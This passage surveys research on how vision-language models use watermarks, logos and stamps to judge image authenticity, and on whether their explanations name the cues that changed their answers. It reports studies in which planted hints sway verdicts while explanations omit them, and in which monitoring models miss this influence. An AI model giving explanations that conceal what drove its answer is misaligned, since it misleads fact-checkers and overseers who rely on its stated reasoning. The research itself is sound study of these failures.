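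A logo is part of the visual tokens, so less attention to the image should weaken the logo along with everything else. The logo would gain influence relative to other visual details only if the model had already written something like "there is a Getty Images watermark" in its reasoning. The logo would then exist as text, while a slightly odd shadow left out of the reasoning would exist only in the image. This combines the two explanations and fits the idea that marks are easy to put into words, but no experiment has tested it on logos.

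Reasoning may also help a model work out what a logo implies. A model has to associate Getty Images with photography to take its logo as evidence that an image is real, and writing out a few steps makes that easier. In that case, reasoning would have increased the use of relevant knowledge, and the mistake would be trusting the logo too much.

Reasoning can also be too short. Liu and colleagues found that accuracy usually rose and then fell as reasoning grew longer, and that models did worse when their reasoning was empty. Larger models were not consistently less affected by logos. Lee and colleagues tested three sizes of Qwen3.5 in reasoning mode on 100 real and 100 fake images. Accuracy on fakes without an overlay rose from 50% for the smallest model to 88% for the largest. The change rate for the Getty logo fell from 64% to 40%, but the rate for the Gemini logo rose from 53% to 74%.

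### When the mark names the right answer

If a model relies on marks, adding marks that point to the correct answer should fix some of its errors. Lee and colleagues tested this on 100 images that Ivy-xDetector had misjudged and 100 that Veritas++ had misjudged. The plain label corrected 64% of Ivy-xDetector's errors and 61% of Veritas++'s, while random words corrected 38% and 15%, respectively.

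Random words corrected so many of Ivy-xDetector's errors because they made it more likely to answer "real". They corrected 74% of its errors on real photographs but only 2% of its errors on fakes. The label "fake" corrected 44% of the errors on fakes, which is better evidence that Ivy-xDetector used the word's meaning.

Adding logos corrected 49% of Ivy-xDetector's errors and 18% of Veritas++'s, only slightly more than adding random words such as "piano basket" did. On fakes, the Gemini logo corrected 2% of Ivy-xDetector's errors, the same share as the random words. This matches the earlier finding that Ivy-xDetector largely ignores that logo.

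The corrected verdicts do not show better detection, because the same label would have pushed the model towards the same answer even if the label had been wrong. This is direct evidence that, in a benchmark with leftover fact-checkers' stamps, a readable label can raise a detector's score without improving how it examines the picture.

### Removing the logo from Gemini's own faces

Salamon, Franqueira and Li (2026), in *Beyond Generation*, removed the marks from faces that Gemini had generated, then asked Gemini whether each face was a real photograph or an AI-generated fake. Images from Gemini's website have a small four-pointed sparkle in the lower right corner and the invisible SynthID watermark, while images from the developer interface have only SynthID.

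Salamon and colleagues cropped out the sparkle. To disrupt SynthID, they had another image model, Realistic Vision V5.1, lightly redraw the pictures. Each of the five sets contained 50 faces.

| Set of faces | Visible logo | SynthID | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer interface | No | Yes | 94% |
| Website | Yes | Yes | 100% |
| Website, cropped | No | Yes | 90% |
| Website, redrawn | Yes | Disrupted | 100% |
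| Website, cropped and redrawn | No | Disrupted | 100% |

Gemini correctly identified every face with both marks and every face with neither as fake. But the experiment included no real photographs, so always answering "fake" would have earned a perfect score, as in NewsGuard's test. The result therefore doesn't show that Gemini could recognize fakes without the marks.

An earlier experiment in the same paper did include real photographs, and two Gemini models in that experiment scored between 40% and 80% on Gemini-made faces. The developer-interface faces on which Gemini scored 94% here came from that experiment. Both results could occur if Gemini also called many real photographs fake, but the paper does not report accuracy on real photographs separately. It also doesn't name the Gemini version that judged the five sets, so the scores may differ because the versions did.

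Redrawing is a further problem because every face without SynthID had passed through a second image model, which may have left traces of its own. Salamon and colleagues think this step probably amplified existing flaws. The 100% score for faces with neither mark may therefore reflect Gemini's ability to recognise redrawn pictures rather than its own unmarked ones. The same objection applies to their suggestion that SynthID makes fakes harder to detect, because they compare cropped faces with SynthID (90%) to cropped faces that had also been redrawn (100%). Redrawing some real photographs as well would have shown whether the process itself led Gemini to answer "fake".

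The data do not support Salamon and colleagues' statement that the visible logo provides the "primary forensic evidence". In the cleanest comparison, accuracy on the website faces fell from 100% to 90% after the logo was cropped out, so 45 of the 50 verdicts stayed the same. Accuracy on the redrawn faces was 100% both with and without the logo, so the logo had no room to improve it.

Even the drop of five faces is weak evidence if only the verdicts count, because five out of five changes would go in the same direction by chance about 6% of the time on a two-sided test. The paper reports 0.75%, apparently because the test used Gemini's probability scores instead of its verdicts. This would also explain the statistically significant difference it reports between two sets that both scored 100%. The logo may well have made Gemini more confident, but that does not make it the main evidence. Elsewhere,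 Salamon and colleagues conclude that watermarks are "supplementary and not essential", which fits the verdicts better.

### Sufficient and necessary cues

In one study, adding a Gemini logo changed about a third of GPT-5.4's correct verdicts on real photographs. In the other, removing one hardly affected Gemini's verdicts on generated faces. These results seem to conflict partly because adding a cue tests whether it is sufficient to produce a verdict, while removing it tests whether it is necessary for that verdict.

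A logo can be sufficient to change a model's verdict to "fake" without being necessary for that verdict. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a logo multiplies the odds of "fake" by ten. A clean photograph starts at odds of 1 to 4, and adding the logo raises them to 10 to 4, which changes the verdict to "fake". A generated face with waxy skin and a strange background starts at 5 to 1. The logo raises those odds to 50 to 1, and cropping it off returns them to 5 to 1, so the verdict is "fake" with or without it. Comparing only verdicts would show the logo's influence on the photograph but miss its equal influence on the generated face.

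With other material, a logo can be necessary for a correct answer, as the Sora watermark was for most of Gemini's correct answers in NewsGuard's test. Whether a logo is necessary therefore depends on what else the model can detect, and logos may become necessary more often as generators improve.

The studies also used different models, images and prompts. Lee and colleagues did not test Gemini, and their images came from two mixed collections, while Salamon and colleagues used portraits from a single company's generator. Salamon and colleagues told Gemini that it was an expert digital forensics analyst, which might make "fake" a more likely answer, whereas GPT-5.4 and Sonnet 5 leaned heavily towards "real". A model that leans towards "fake" will keep that verdict when a logo is removed, and one that leans towards "real" will easily drop a "fake" verdict when a Getty logo is added.

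One experiment could separate these explanations by showing Gemini and GPT-5.4 real photographs and Gemini-made faces, each with and without the sparkle, and asking both models the same question. It could use the 50 real portraits that Salamon and colleagues already have. If Gemini called those portraits fake once they had a sparkle, the logo would be enough to make Gemini call an image fake as well. Someone could then discredit a genuine photograph by pasting the logo on it, even though cropping the logo off a fake would seldom help a forger.

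## Whether the explanation names the cue that changed the answer

The overlay experiments measured how often a logo changed a verdict, but not how often the explanation then mentioned the logo. An explanation alone can't show which cue mattered, because a model swayed by a Getty Images logo could still cite natural lighting. To find out, a researcher has to run a counterfactual test, such as removing the logo, and compare the result with the explanation.

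### Removing an object from the picture

*Counterfactual Tests for Measuring Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness in Visual Language Models* (2026) used an image editor to remove one ordinary object, such as a stroller or a pair of sunglasses, from each picture. Eight open VLMs answered the same multiple-choice question about both versions, for 5,307 pairs in all. Another model then checked whether the explanations named the removed object. The prompts had told the VLMs to mention only objects relevant to their decision.

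Explanations named the object in 34% to 59% of the cases where removing it changed the answer, depending on the model, the dataset and the prompt. They also named objects whose removal did not change the answer. In one set of tests, Qwen3.5-9B named the object in 841 cases, and in 660 of those its answer was the same with and without the object.

These counts overstate both problems somewhat. An object can shift the probabilities without changing the answer, so some of the 660 mentions were probably justified. The editing process also changed some answers. When the researchers ran 500 pictures through the editor with instructions to leave everything in place, Qwen3.5-9B changed 3.6% of its answers, compared with 9.4% when the editor removed an object. More than a third of the changed answers may therefore have had nothing to do with the object, and leaving it out of those explanations would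 have been correct.

To pick up smaller effects, the researchers measured how far the probabilities of the answers moved between the two versions:

$$\text{shift} = \frac{1}{2}\sum_k \left| p_{a,k} - p_{b,k} \right|,$$

where $p_{a,k}$ and $p_{b,k}$ are the probabilities of option $k$ for the original and the edited picture. They then correlated this shift with whether the explanations named the object. A correlation of 0 would mean that mentions carry no information about influence. When the models answered first and explained afterwards, the average correlations on the two datasets were 0.30 and 0.26. When the models reasoned first, they were 0.20 and 0.13.

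So a mention is weak evidence of influence. Explanations written after the answer did better, which is surprising because they might seem more likely to be invented justifications. This may be because reasoning written before the answer was usually about twice as long, and a model that describes more of the picture will name more objects that don't matter.

### Planted hints

A planted hint makes the test more precise, because the researcher knows that the hint has no bearing on the correct answer. In *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, Zaman and Srivastava (2025) describe the usual procedure for text-only language models. The researcher asks a multiple-choice question and records the answer, then picks one of the other options at random and asks again with a line such as "A Stanford professor thinks the answer is B" at the top. The researcher keeps only the questions on which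 the model switches to the hinted option. A second language model then judges whether each explanation mentions the hint.

Young's *Lie to Me* (2026) traces the method to Turpin and colleagues, who showed in 2023 that a suggestion attributed to an expert could change models' answers without appearing in their explanations. In 2025, Chen and colleagues planted six kinds of hint in exam questions. Young reports that Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hints that had changed its answers 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39% of the time. Explanations that left out the hint tended to be longer than those that mentioned it.

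Young planted the same six kinds of hint in 498 questions for 12 open reasoning models. The rate at which models acknowledged the hints ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, so the two earlier figures don't describe reasoning models in general. The rates also depend on how the explanations are classified. Three methods gave overall rates up to 12.9 percentage points apart for the same 10,276 explanations.

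A keyword search found acknowledgment of the hint in about 87.5% of the models' working notes but in only 28.6% of their final answers. Young suggests that the models suppress the acknowledgment, but the final answers may omit the hint because they are shorter. People who ask a chatbot about a photograph mostly read the final answer, so the lower figure is more relevant here.

Models also give unfaithful explanations when researchers have not planted artificial hints. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) reports such explanations on standard benchmarks.

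### Incomplete or unfaithful?

Zaman and Srivastava object to the usual conclusion from these studies. An explanation compresses a large computation into a few sentences, so one that omits a hint may be incomplete and still describe real reasoning. Their own tests of three small models reproduced the usual result: when an answer followed the hint, the explanation failed to acknowledge it at least 80% of the time. But when they drew many explanations for each question, the chance that at least one of 16 explanations mentioned the professor was close to 90% for Gemma 3 4B. They take this as a sign that the hint was part of the reasoning and that single explanations often left it out.

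The chance of at least one mention rises with the number of attempts whatever the cause, which weakens that argument. A model that mentioned the professor at random in 13% of explanations would do so at least once in 16 independent attempts 89% of the time. Zaman and Srivastava reply that extra attempts hardly raised the chance that a model mentioned hints placed in metadata, but a starting rate close to zero would produce the same result.

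Their other argument is stronger. They took an explanation that a model had written under the hint, removed the hint from the question, and measured how far the explanation alone pushed the answer:

$$\text{indirect effect} = \mathbb{E}\left[p_h(x, c_h) - p_h(x, c)\right].$$

Here $p_h$ is the probability of the hinted option, $x$ is the question without the hint, $c$ is the explanation written without the hint, and $c_h$ is the explanation written with the hint. For the professor hint, this effect differed from zero for all three small models on all three tasks, even though the explanations never mentioned the professor.

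If the same holds for images, a Getty logo could lead the model to write a sentence about natural lighting, and that sentence could then contribute to the verdict "real". Even then, the explanation would not help a fact-checker, who would examine the lighting and never learn about the logo.

### From written hints to cues in images

Balasubramanian, Basu and Feizi (2025), in *A Closer Look at Bias and Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, extended the method to VLMs. They used 100 questions about which of two objects, one in a red box and one in a blue box, was closer to the camera. For written cues, they added a hint, put asterisks around one option or swapped the order of the options. For the image versions, they printed a hint on the picture, thickened the outline around one box or swapped the objects' left and right positions.

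Balasubramanian and colleagues asked each question twice, once with the cue favouring the correct answer and once with it favouring the wrong one. They then examined explanations from pairs in which the answer changed with the cue. GPT-4.1 sorted these explanations into those that said the model relied on the cue, those that mentioned the cue but set it aside, and those that did not mention it. Only the first group counted as faithful, a stricter standard than requiring the explanation to mention the cue.

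Four of the 12 models (QVQ, o4-mini and two versions of Gemini 2.5) were trained to reason through reinforcement learning, which rewards correct answers. Their explanations disclosed relying on cues far more often than those of the other eight models, whose rate was effectively zero when they were shown example questions first. The four models still reported image cues less often than written ones. They sometimes reported a hint printed on the picture but hardly ever mentioned the thickness of a box or the position of an object.

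The contrast was starker in two collections of real photographs. In Waterbirds, models classify birds as water birds or land birds, and the background usually indicates which type it is. Between 41% and 94% of explanations, depending on the model, cited the background. In CelebA, models judge whether a celebrity's hair is blond, and blond hair is more common among the women. At most 1% of explanations cited gender. Balasubramanian and colleagues suggest that models report cues that seem reasonable to use, and a lake is a more acceptable reason for answering "water bird" than a person's gender is for answering "blond".

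Part of the contrast may simply reflect how often each cue affected the answer. Accuracy fell by 7 to 64 points on Waterbirds when the background was misleading, but by no more than 10 points on CelebA when gender was misleading. If gender seldom affected the answer, there was usually no reason for an explanation to cite it.

A watermark is legitimate evidence about whether an image is authentic. If Balasubramanian and colleagues are right, models should therefore mention watermarks more readily than thick boxes, and citing a watermark that didn't affect the answer may be a more common problem than omitting one that did. A model could still fail to mention a faint logo that it only weakly detected, even if the logo changed its answer.

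Some explanations revealed the cue's influence without mentioning the cue. One model wrote that a refrigerator looked smaller and more distant than a door, then concluded that the refrigerator was closer. Such contradictions were more common when the cue favoured the wrong answer, so finding one is grounds for suspicion even with a single image. They were less common with image cues, which models also report least.

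*Reasoning Dynamics and the Limits of Monitoring Modality Reliance in Vision-Language Models* (Sánchez Villegas, Lewis-Lim and colleagues, 2026) tested what a reader can detect without knowing which cue to look for. The study gave four VLMs mathematics problems printed entirely inside an image and added misleading hints as text. Another model then read the explanations. In one test, it was told that there might be a hint and judged whether the hint had affected the answer. In the other, it judged only whether the VLM had relied mainly on text or on the image.

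For models trained to reason, the reader did better when it knew about the hint. When it didn't, it often mistook a hinted answer for genuine visual reasoning because the long explanation was so coherent. The other models mentioned hints less often, but their shorter explanations contradicted the picture, which the uninformed reader could notice. Someone reading a chatbot's account of a news photograph normally doesn't know about such hints either.

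Sánchez Villegas and colleagues also printed the hints inside the image. For most hints, this made little difference to how much they influenced the answer or how easily the reader detected that influence. The contrast with the thick boxes suggests that explicit wording matters more than whether a cue is in the text or the picture.

### Counting errors and silence separately

These studies don't establish whether a model that acknowledges a cue also resists it better. Rahimiakbar and colleagues tested this with four open models: Qwen2.5-VL-7B, Qwen3.5-9B, InternVL3.5-8B and Gemma3-4B. The questions concerned the colours of drawn polygons, recoloured photographs, and pairs of pictures to compare for style or similarity. A cue pointed to one of the answer options, through either marks on the image or a written suggestion, but left intact the evidence needed to answer correctly.

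The main comparison uses only scenes that a model answered correctly without cues and for which it gave a valid answer under both cued conditions. For each scene $i$, let $F_i$ be 1 if the model chooses the endorsed wrong option and 0 otherwise. Let $A_i$ be 1 if the explanation mentions at least one cue and 0 otherwise. Over $n$ scenes,

$$\text{targeted-error rate} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} F_i, \qquad \text{silent-failure rate} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} F_i(1 - A_i).$$

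If there are any targeted errors, it follows that

$$\text{silent-failure rate} = \text{targeted-error rate} \times (1 - \text{share of errors with acknowledgment}).$$

The silent-failure rate can fall because the model follows the cue less often, or because it follows the cue just as often but mentions it more often. Only a fall in the targeted-error rate shows that the model has become more resistant to the cue.

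Rahimiakbar and colleagues tested Qwen2.5-VL-7B on its 50 qualifying polygon scenes. They first put misleading marks on the image, then added a written suggestion endorsing the same wrong option.

| Outcome | Marks on the image | Marks and written suggestion |
|---|---|---|
| Followed, with acknowledgment | 4 | 43 |
| Followed, without acknowledgment | 40 | 6 |
| Resisted, with acknowledgment | 3 | 0 |
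| Resisted, without acknowledgment | 3 | 1 |

Errors rose from 44 to 49 out of 50 scenes (88% to 98%), while silent failures fell from 40 to 6 (80% to 12%). The formula gives 0.88 × (1 − 4/44) = 0.80 for the first condition and 0.98 × (1 − 43/49) = 0.12 for the second. Silent failures alone would suggest a large improvement, even though the model answered correctly on only one scene in the second condition.

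The explanations also tended to mention the written suggestion and omit the marks. Of the 49 errors with both cues, 35 explanations mentioned only the written suggestion, three only the marks, five both and six neither. The marks therefore went unmentioned in 41 errors, compared with 40 before the written suggestion appeared, so nearly all of the increase in disclosure concerned the written suggestion.

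The model could have omitted the marks in these 41 cases because it failed to recognise them as marks, or because it recognised them but left them out of its explanations. The marks clearly affected the computation, since the model had answered all 50 scenes correctly without them. But Rahimiakbar and colleagues did not test whether the model could identify the marks when asked, so they cannot tell these two possibilities apart.

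### Why disclosure did not bring resistance

The written suggestion gave the model another push towards the wrong option and something easy to mention in its explanation. It can therefore lead to more errors and fewer explanations that leave out the cue, without either effect causing the other. For the same reason, the experiment can't show that acknowledging a cue makes a model more likely to follow it.

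Rahimiakbar and colleagues chose this comparison as their main one after the fact, without a dated plan. The 95% interval for the rise in errors runs from 2 to 18 percentage points, but it includes zero after correction for all 24 comparisons. The evidence for the fall in silent failures is much stronger, with an interval of 56 to 80 points. Their argument requires only that errors did not fall to match, and there was no sign that they did.

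The other models and tasks give a mixed picture. Each cell below gives the count with marks alone, then with both cues.

| Task and model | Scenes | Errors | Silent failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Polygons, Qwen3.5 | 48 | 8 → 24 | 2 → 0 |
| Polygons, InternVL3.5 | 33 | 31 → 33 | 4 → 0 |
| Polygons, Gemma3 | 18 | 15 → 16 | 7 → 11 |
| Photographs, Qwen2.5 | 68 | 19 → 57 | 19 → 49 or 50 |
| Photographs, Qwen3.5 | 45 | 0 → 8 | 0 → 2 |
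| Photographs, InternVL3.5 | 41 | 12 → 27 | 12 → 14 |
| Photographs, Gemma3 | 26 | 8 → 24 | 7 → 23 |

Errors rose in every row. Silent failures fell only for two of these models on polygons, and they rose for all four models on the photographs. Several of the samples are very small.

Qwen3.5's polygon results show most clearly that whether a model mentions a cue reveals little about whether it resisted the cue. When both cues were present, its explanations mentioned a cue on all 48 scenes, but the model followed the cues on 24 of them and resisted on the other 24.

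Rahimiakbar and colleagues also compared answers within each condition. In 11 of 12 summaries, responses that acknowledged a cue had lower odds of resisting it than responses that did not. They treat this comparison as exploratory, and leaving out a single model reverses the direction of the difference in six of the 12 summaries.

Warning the model had a similar effect to adding a second cue. In one condition, the model was told that the written suggestion came from an earlier annotator who might be wrong. On 49 polygon scenes, silent failures fell from 39 to 5, but errors stayed at 43 because the model still followed the suggestion, though it now usually mentioned the doubtful source.

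Newer commercial models also varied by task. GPT-6 Luna followed the cues on 19 of 22 picture comparisons and never acknowledged them, but it did not follow them on any of 48 recoloured photographs. Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite followed them on 20 of 42 polygon scenes and acknowledged them every time. These runs used different protocols, so their results can't be used to rank the companies' models.

### How much the stated reasons contribute

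A further experiment is relevant to whether the observations in an explanation support the answer or only accompany it. Rahimiakbar and colleagues gave Qwen2.5-VL-7B 50 recoloured photographs with misleading cues and varied the text it continued from. The model answered 3 correctly when continuing from its original explanation, 30 from an explanation it had written for the same scene without cues, and 38 from only its earlier answer, with no reasoning. When the researchers removed the part of the cue-free explanation that identified the answer, the model answered 1 correctly.

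The stated answer seems to have moved the model much more than the reasons did. But the edited explanations contained mostly general strategies, so explanations full of specific observations might have helped more. The result also limits what can be concluded from Zaman and Srivastava's indirect effect, because an explanation written under a hint may push the model towards the hinted option simply by naming it.

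### From endorsed options to marks on news images

In fact-checking, the closest parallel to Rahimiakbar and colleagues' marks is a stamp such as "FALSE" printed across an image, which indicates one of the options when a test offers "true" and "false". On all 100 polygon scenes, including those that Qwen2.5-VL-7B got wrong without cues, marks indicating the correct option raised the model's score from 50 to 91, and misleading marks lowered it from 50 to 4.

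The parallel is looser for a generator's watermark or an agency's logo, which indicates a source from which the model must infer the answer. Such a mark often points to the correct answer, so a researcher can't count every verdict that follows it as an error. The percentages don't apply to these marks either, because they describe questions that the models could already answer from the picture, whereas the chatbots usually failed on NewsGuard's videos without the watermark.

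An overlay experiment on news images could use the same counting method, recording for each image whether the logo changed the verdict and whether the explanation mentioned it, with a separate tally for every cue. Nobody has yet run that test. Separate tallies matter because a disputed picture rarely appears without other cues. A post may combine a logo in the corner with a caption that makes a claim, and a chatbot might discuss the caption at length without mentioning the logo that affected its verdict. In 41 of Qwen2.5-VL-7B's 49 errors, the marks affected the verdict and the explanation left them out.

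## Ways to detect and reduce reliance on marks

Any edit to an image can change a model's verdict, so without a control, removing a mark and asking again shows little about whether the model relied on it. A full counterfactual test compares three versions of each image: the original, a copy without the mark, and a control copy with a different area edited out.

1. Find the mark. A person or a text-recognition program draws a box around it, on every frame if the mark moves around a video.
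2. Remove it. Editing software fills the box with a continuation of the background.
3. Make the control. The same software fills a box of the same size elsewhere on the original, where there is no mark and nothing that bears on the question.
4. Ask the same question about all three versions, each in a new chat.
5. Compare the answers. Record whether each edit changed the verdict, and whether the explanation for the original cites the mark.

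The fourth step has to be strict, because small changes to a model's input can have large effects. Kim and colleagues showed each model four labelled practice faces before the test, and swapping these for others changed about a quarter of the verdicts on individual images. In Salamon and colleagues' tests, Gemini 2.5's accuracy fell by 17.1%, to below chance, when a real photograph appeared next to the generated one. Showing a model the marked and unmarked versions together would therefore not be the same test as showing them separately.

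The first step requires the tester to know what to look for. For almost a decade, nobody knew to look for the watermark in the horse photographs. *SPELUNKA* (2026) describes a framework for finding unanticipated associations in VLMs and giving them meaningful names, without a set classification task. Such a method could suggest marks to test, but the removal test is still needed to find out whether they change verdicts.

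### A worked example

Suppose a tester has 100 marked images (all numbers here are invented). Removing the mark changes the verdict for 40 images, and the control edit changes it for 8. The model's explanations cite the mark for 60 of the original images. Removing the mark changes the verdict for 30 of those 60 and for 10 of the other 40.

| | Explanation cites the mark | Explanation does not cite it | Total |
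|---|---|---|---|
| Verdict changed without the mark | 30 | 10 | 40 |
| Verdict did not change | 30 | 30 | 60 |
| Total | 60 | 40 | 100 |

Judging by the control, about 8 of the 40 changes would have happened whatever the tester had edited out. That leaves about 32 due to the mark itself, with a 95% interval of roughly 20 to 44. This supports the claim that the model relies on the mark for about a third of its verdicts on images like these.

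The evidence for silent influence is much weaker, because the tester can't tell which 8 changes were due to chance. The mark silently influenced between 2 and 10 verdicts, depending on how many of those 8 changes were among the 10 images in the top right cell. Asking each question several times would narrow this range.

An explanation that cites a mark is some evidence that the verdict depends on it. Removing the mark changed the verdict for 50% of the images whose explanations cited it and for 25% of the rest. Some of the citations in cases where the verdict stayed the same may still be justified, if the mark made the model more certain.

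To tell whether the model was wrong to use the mark, the tester also has to know the right answers.

### Choosing a model by its reliance

A developer who has to pick one of several models can run the same kind of test on each. Mohammad and Younis (2026), in *Shift-Reliance Alignment*, turn the results into a forecast of how many errors each model will make on new images. Their questions all have the form "is there a [object]?". For a single cue, the forecast is

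$$\text{predicted error} = E_0 + R \times d,$$

where $E_0$ is the model's error rate on questions for which no cue is misleading, $R$ is its reliance (the extra error when the cue is misleading), and $d$ is the share of the new questions on which the cue misleads.

To measure reliance on written labels, Mohammad and Younis paste a label naming an absent object onto a photograph and ask whether that object is there. Then they swap it for a label naming an object that is present:

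$$R = P(\text{yes} \mid \text{label names an absent object}) - P(\text{yes} \mid \text{label names a present object}).$$

For a photograph of a dog, the labels might read "banana" and "dog", and the question would be whether there is a banana. Both labels cover part of the picture and add writing to it, so the difference in the model's answers comes from the meaning of the word. The measurement uses 100 photographs and two styles of label.

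The best choice of model depends on how often the cue misleads. In an invented example, model A has an error rate of 5% and a reliance of 0.40, and model B has an error rate of 10% and a reliance of 0.05. Without misleading labels, A is better. If half the questions have a misleading label, A's predicted error rate is 25% and B's is 12.5%. Their predicted error rates are equal when about one question in seven has a misleading label.

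Mohammad and Younis tested the method on SCAM, a collection of 1,162 photographs in which a handwritten sticker or sign names the wrong object. SCAM also has a clean copy of each photograph and a copy with the word pasted on digitally. For 30 open VLMs, reliance measured with pasted labels had a rank correlation of 0.76 with the rise in false "yes" answers caused by the real stickers. For the nine models held back while they designed the score, the correlation was 0.93, with a 95% interval of 0.58 to 1.00. They fixed their predictions before any of the models answered a question about SCAM, which makes this good evidence that a simple test with pasted words can identify the models that real writing misleads.

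But the full score was no better than the ordinary error rate at picking a model for SCAM. Both chose InternVL3-14B, which got 16.3% of the answers wrong, while the best model, Qwen3-VL-8B, got 11.5% wrong. The reliance term was accurate, but a model's error rate on the original photographs barely predicted its error rate on SCAM's clean copies. The method did better with overlaid sentences denying that a visible object was there. Its choices were within 3 percentage points of the best model, while choices based on the models' own confidence were more than 40 points behind, because misled models remained confident.

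### Reliance on one cue does not predict reliance on another

Across 18 models, reliance on overlaid text had a rank correlation of −0.34 with reliance on scene context, such as assuming there is a fork because there is a plate (95% interval −0.76 to 0.20), so the two may be unrelated. The correlation was negative even between two kinds of text, at −0.50 between reliance on sentences denying an object and harm from SCAM's stickers, which name an object. Mohammad and Younis conclude that a test predicts failures only for the cue it matches.

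Measured reliance on marks also depends on the overlay style and the type of question. In six models, a new style of overlay changed answers 1.6 to 2.3 times as often as predicted from tests with a single earlier style. When models had to name the object in their own words, their reliance on stickers had almost no correlation (−0.02) with their reliance on them when answering yes/no questions.

Mohammad and Younis studied the presence of objects and did not test logos or authenticity. Still, their results are a strong reason not to give a model one overall score for resistance to marks. A chatbot that handles Sora watermarks well could still follow a Getty logo or a stamp. In Lee and colleagues' overlay experiment, for example, GLM almost ignored the Gemini logo but usually followed the word "fake". Results from a test that asks only for "real" or "fake" also may not carry over to one that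 asks for an explanation.

Even the newest models need to be tested. *Causal-HalBench* (2025) found that a newer model such as Qwen2.5-VL can beat an older one on general benchmarks yet be markedly more susceptible to misleading context. *Scaling Vision-Language Models Is Not Enough to Mitigate Bias* (2026) compared 194 CLIP-style models and found that the size and curation of the training data predicted robustness to spurious cues more reliably than other design choices did.

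### Remedies and the material behind them

Researchers have tried several ways to reduce reliance on spurious cues, but often on cues other than marks or on models other than VLMs.

| Remedy | Material in the test | What it was tried on |
|---|---|---|
| Screening by text recognition | Handwritten and pasted words | Text-recognition software |
| Masking marks | Sora videos and Gemini faces | Chatbots |
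| Warning about spurious features | Misleading objects and backgrounds | VLMs |
| Asking for evidence first | Marks and text endorsing an answer | VLMs |
| Fine-tuning | Misleading objects and backgrounds | VLMs |
| Training on counterexamples | A copyright tag | Image classifiers |
| Checking sources and linking reasons | Posts without stamps | A fact-checking system |

Warnings, fine-tuning and source checks are proposals for reducing reliance on marks on disputed images, and the evidence for them is indirect. The masking tests measured what a watermark contributes to the verdicts and were not designed to improve them.

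### Screening and masking

RW-Post doesn't report a separate error rate for its stamp filter on stamped images, but Mohammad and Younis report error rates for a similar task. Their text-recognition program found the misleading word for 80% of the questions about handwritten stickers and wrongly flagged at most 0.5% of the other questions. It found nearly all the words pasted on digitally. Fact-checkers' stamps are printed, so the result for digital words is probably more relevant to them, although diagonal or see-through lettering may be harder to read.

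Even at the lower rate, filtering would help a benchmark a great deal. If 300 of 2,000 test posts carry a stamp, a filter that finds 80% of the stamped posts leaves 60, and copying those stamps could add at most about 3 points to a model's accuracy. Filtering also makes the dataset smaller, as with RW-Post. It doesn't help a chatbot in use, because users want answers about stamped pictures too.

Masking covers the mark before the model sees the image. This prevents the mark from swaying the verdict, but it also removes any evidence the mark provides. That loss was large for NewsGuard's Sora videos and small for Salamon and colleagues' generated portraits. Masking is useful for testing how well a model examines a picture, but it is a poor default for a service that people ask about suspicious videos.

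A system could keep the evidence a mark provides by judging the masked picture and the mark separately. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the masked picture gives odds of 1 to 4 (a 20% chance) that a video is synthetic. If a check of the file's origin confirms the Sora watermark, and confirmed watermarks have a likelihood ratio of 100, the odds become 25 to 1 (about 96%). If nothing confirms the watermark and pasted logos are common, the ratio might be 2.5, which raises the chance to only about 38%. This calculation is valid only if the two pieces of evidence are independent, and somebody would have to estimate the ratios from real posts and keep them up to date.

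### Warning the model about spurious features

The easiest remedy to apply is an instruction to the model. *Escaping the SpuriVerse* (Yang, Lee and colleagues, 2025) provides the best measurements of how well this works, using a benchmark built from GPT-4o's mistakes. GPT-4o answered 55,911 multiple-choice questions about images and got 11,225 wrong. It then picked out 1,717 of those errors that a spurious feature might have caused, and human reviewers accepted 194 of them.

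To check that the feature caused the errors, Yang and colleagues generated ten images with it and ten without it for each question. For example, an image might show someone holding an umbrella in sunshine, which could lead a model to answer that it is raining. They kept a question only if GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash or Qwen-VL-Max was at least 30 percentage points less accurate when the feature was present. This left 124 questions, each with its original image and ten generated ones, for a total of 1,364 items. The features are objects, backgrounds and resemblances, not watermarks or labels.

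All 15 models tested did worse on the 124 original images than random guessing, which would score 40.7%. The best two reached 37.9%. On ordinary questions from the same sources, the 15 models scored between 64% and 85%. Part of this gap comes from selecting questions that GPT-4o got wrong, which are likely to be hard for other reasons as well. The models are also old (o3, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Llama 3.2 were among them), so the scores are weak evidence about current chatbots.

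Yang and colleagues then tried two prompts on three of the models. In the first, they asked for step-by-step reasoning. In the second, they warned the model that the image might contain spurious features, and asked it to describe these and then answer without relying on them. The table gives accuracy in per cent.

| Model | Original images: direct | Step by step | Warned | Ordinary questions: direct | Warned |
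|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 16.1 | 25.0 | 41.9 | 80.5 | 78.6 |
| Llama-3.2-11B | 35.5 | 33.1 | 50.0 | 69.6 | 69.4 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 37.9 | 37.9 | 51.6 | 70.2 | 72.2 |

The warning raised accuracy by 14 to 26 points on the original images and lowered it by at most 2 points on ordinary questions. That is a good result for one instruction, but the models still got about half of the misleading questions wrong. The size of the gain is uncertain. On the generated images, Llama scored 52.5% with the warning. With the direct prompt, it scored 29.8% in this experiment and 42.6% in the main one, so the improvement is about 23 or 10 points, depending on which baseline is used.

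A warning like this could backfire with marks, because a model that treats every logo as spurious would also ignore a genuine Sora watermark. A better instruction would be to check what the mark shows, who could have added it, and whether anything else in the image supports the same verdict.

### Asking for evidence first

Rahimiakbar and colleagues tested a prompt that tells the model to give visual evidence and acknowledge any cues, in addition to its usual reasoning and answer. On 40 polygon scenes with misleading marks and text, the prompt cut Qwen2.5-VL-7B's silent failures from 6 to 0. The model still made 39 errors and followed the cues as often as before, but it now mentioned them every time.

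On 65 recoloured photographs, the same prompt increased errors from 54 to 62 (83.1% to 95.4%), a rise of 12.3 percentage points with a 95% interval of 4.6 to 21.5. Although the prompt asked for cues to be acknowledged, the number of explanations for wrong answers that mentioned one fell from at least 7 to 2.

Across 12 combinations of model and task, errors increased in seven, fell in three and stayed the same in two. Silent failures fell in only four. The prompt therefore does not reliably reduce either problem. Rahimiakbar and colleagues tested the requests for evidence and acknowledgment together, so they can't say which one did the harm. The request for evidence may lead the model to write down the suggested colour as though it had observed it, and then to base its answer on that sentence.

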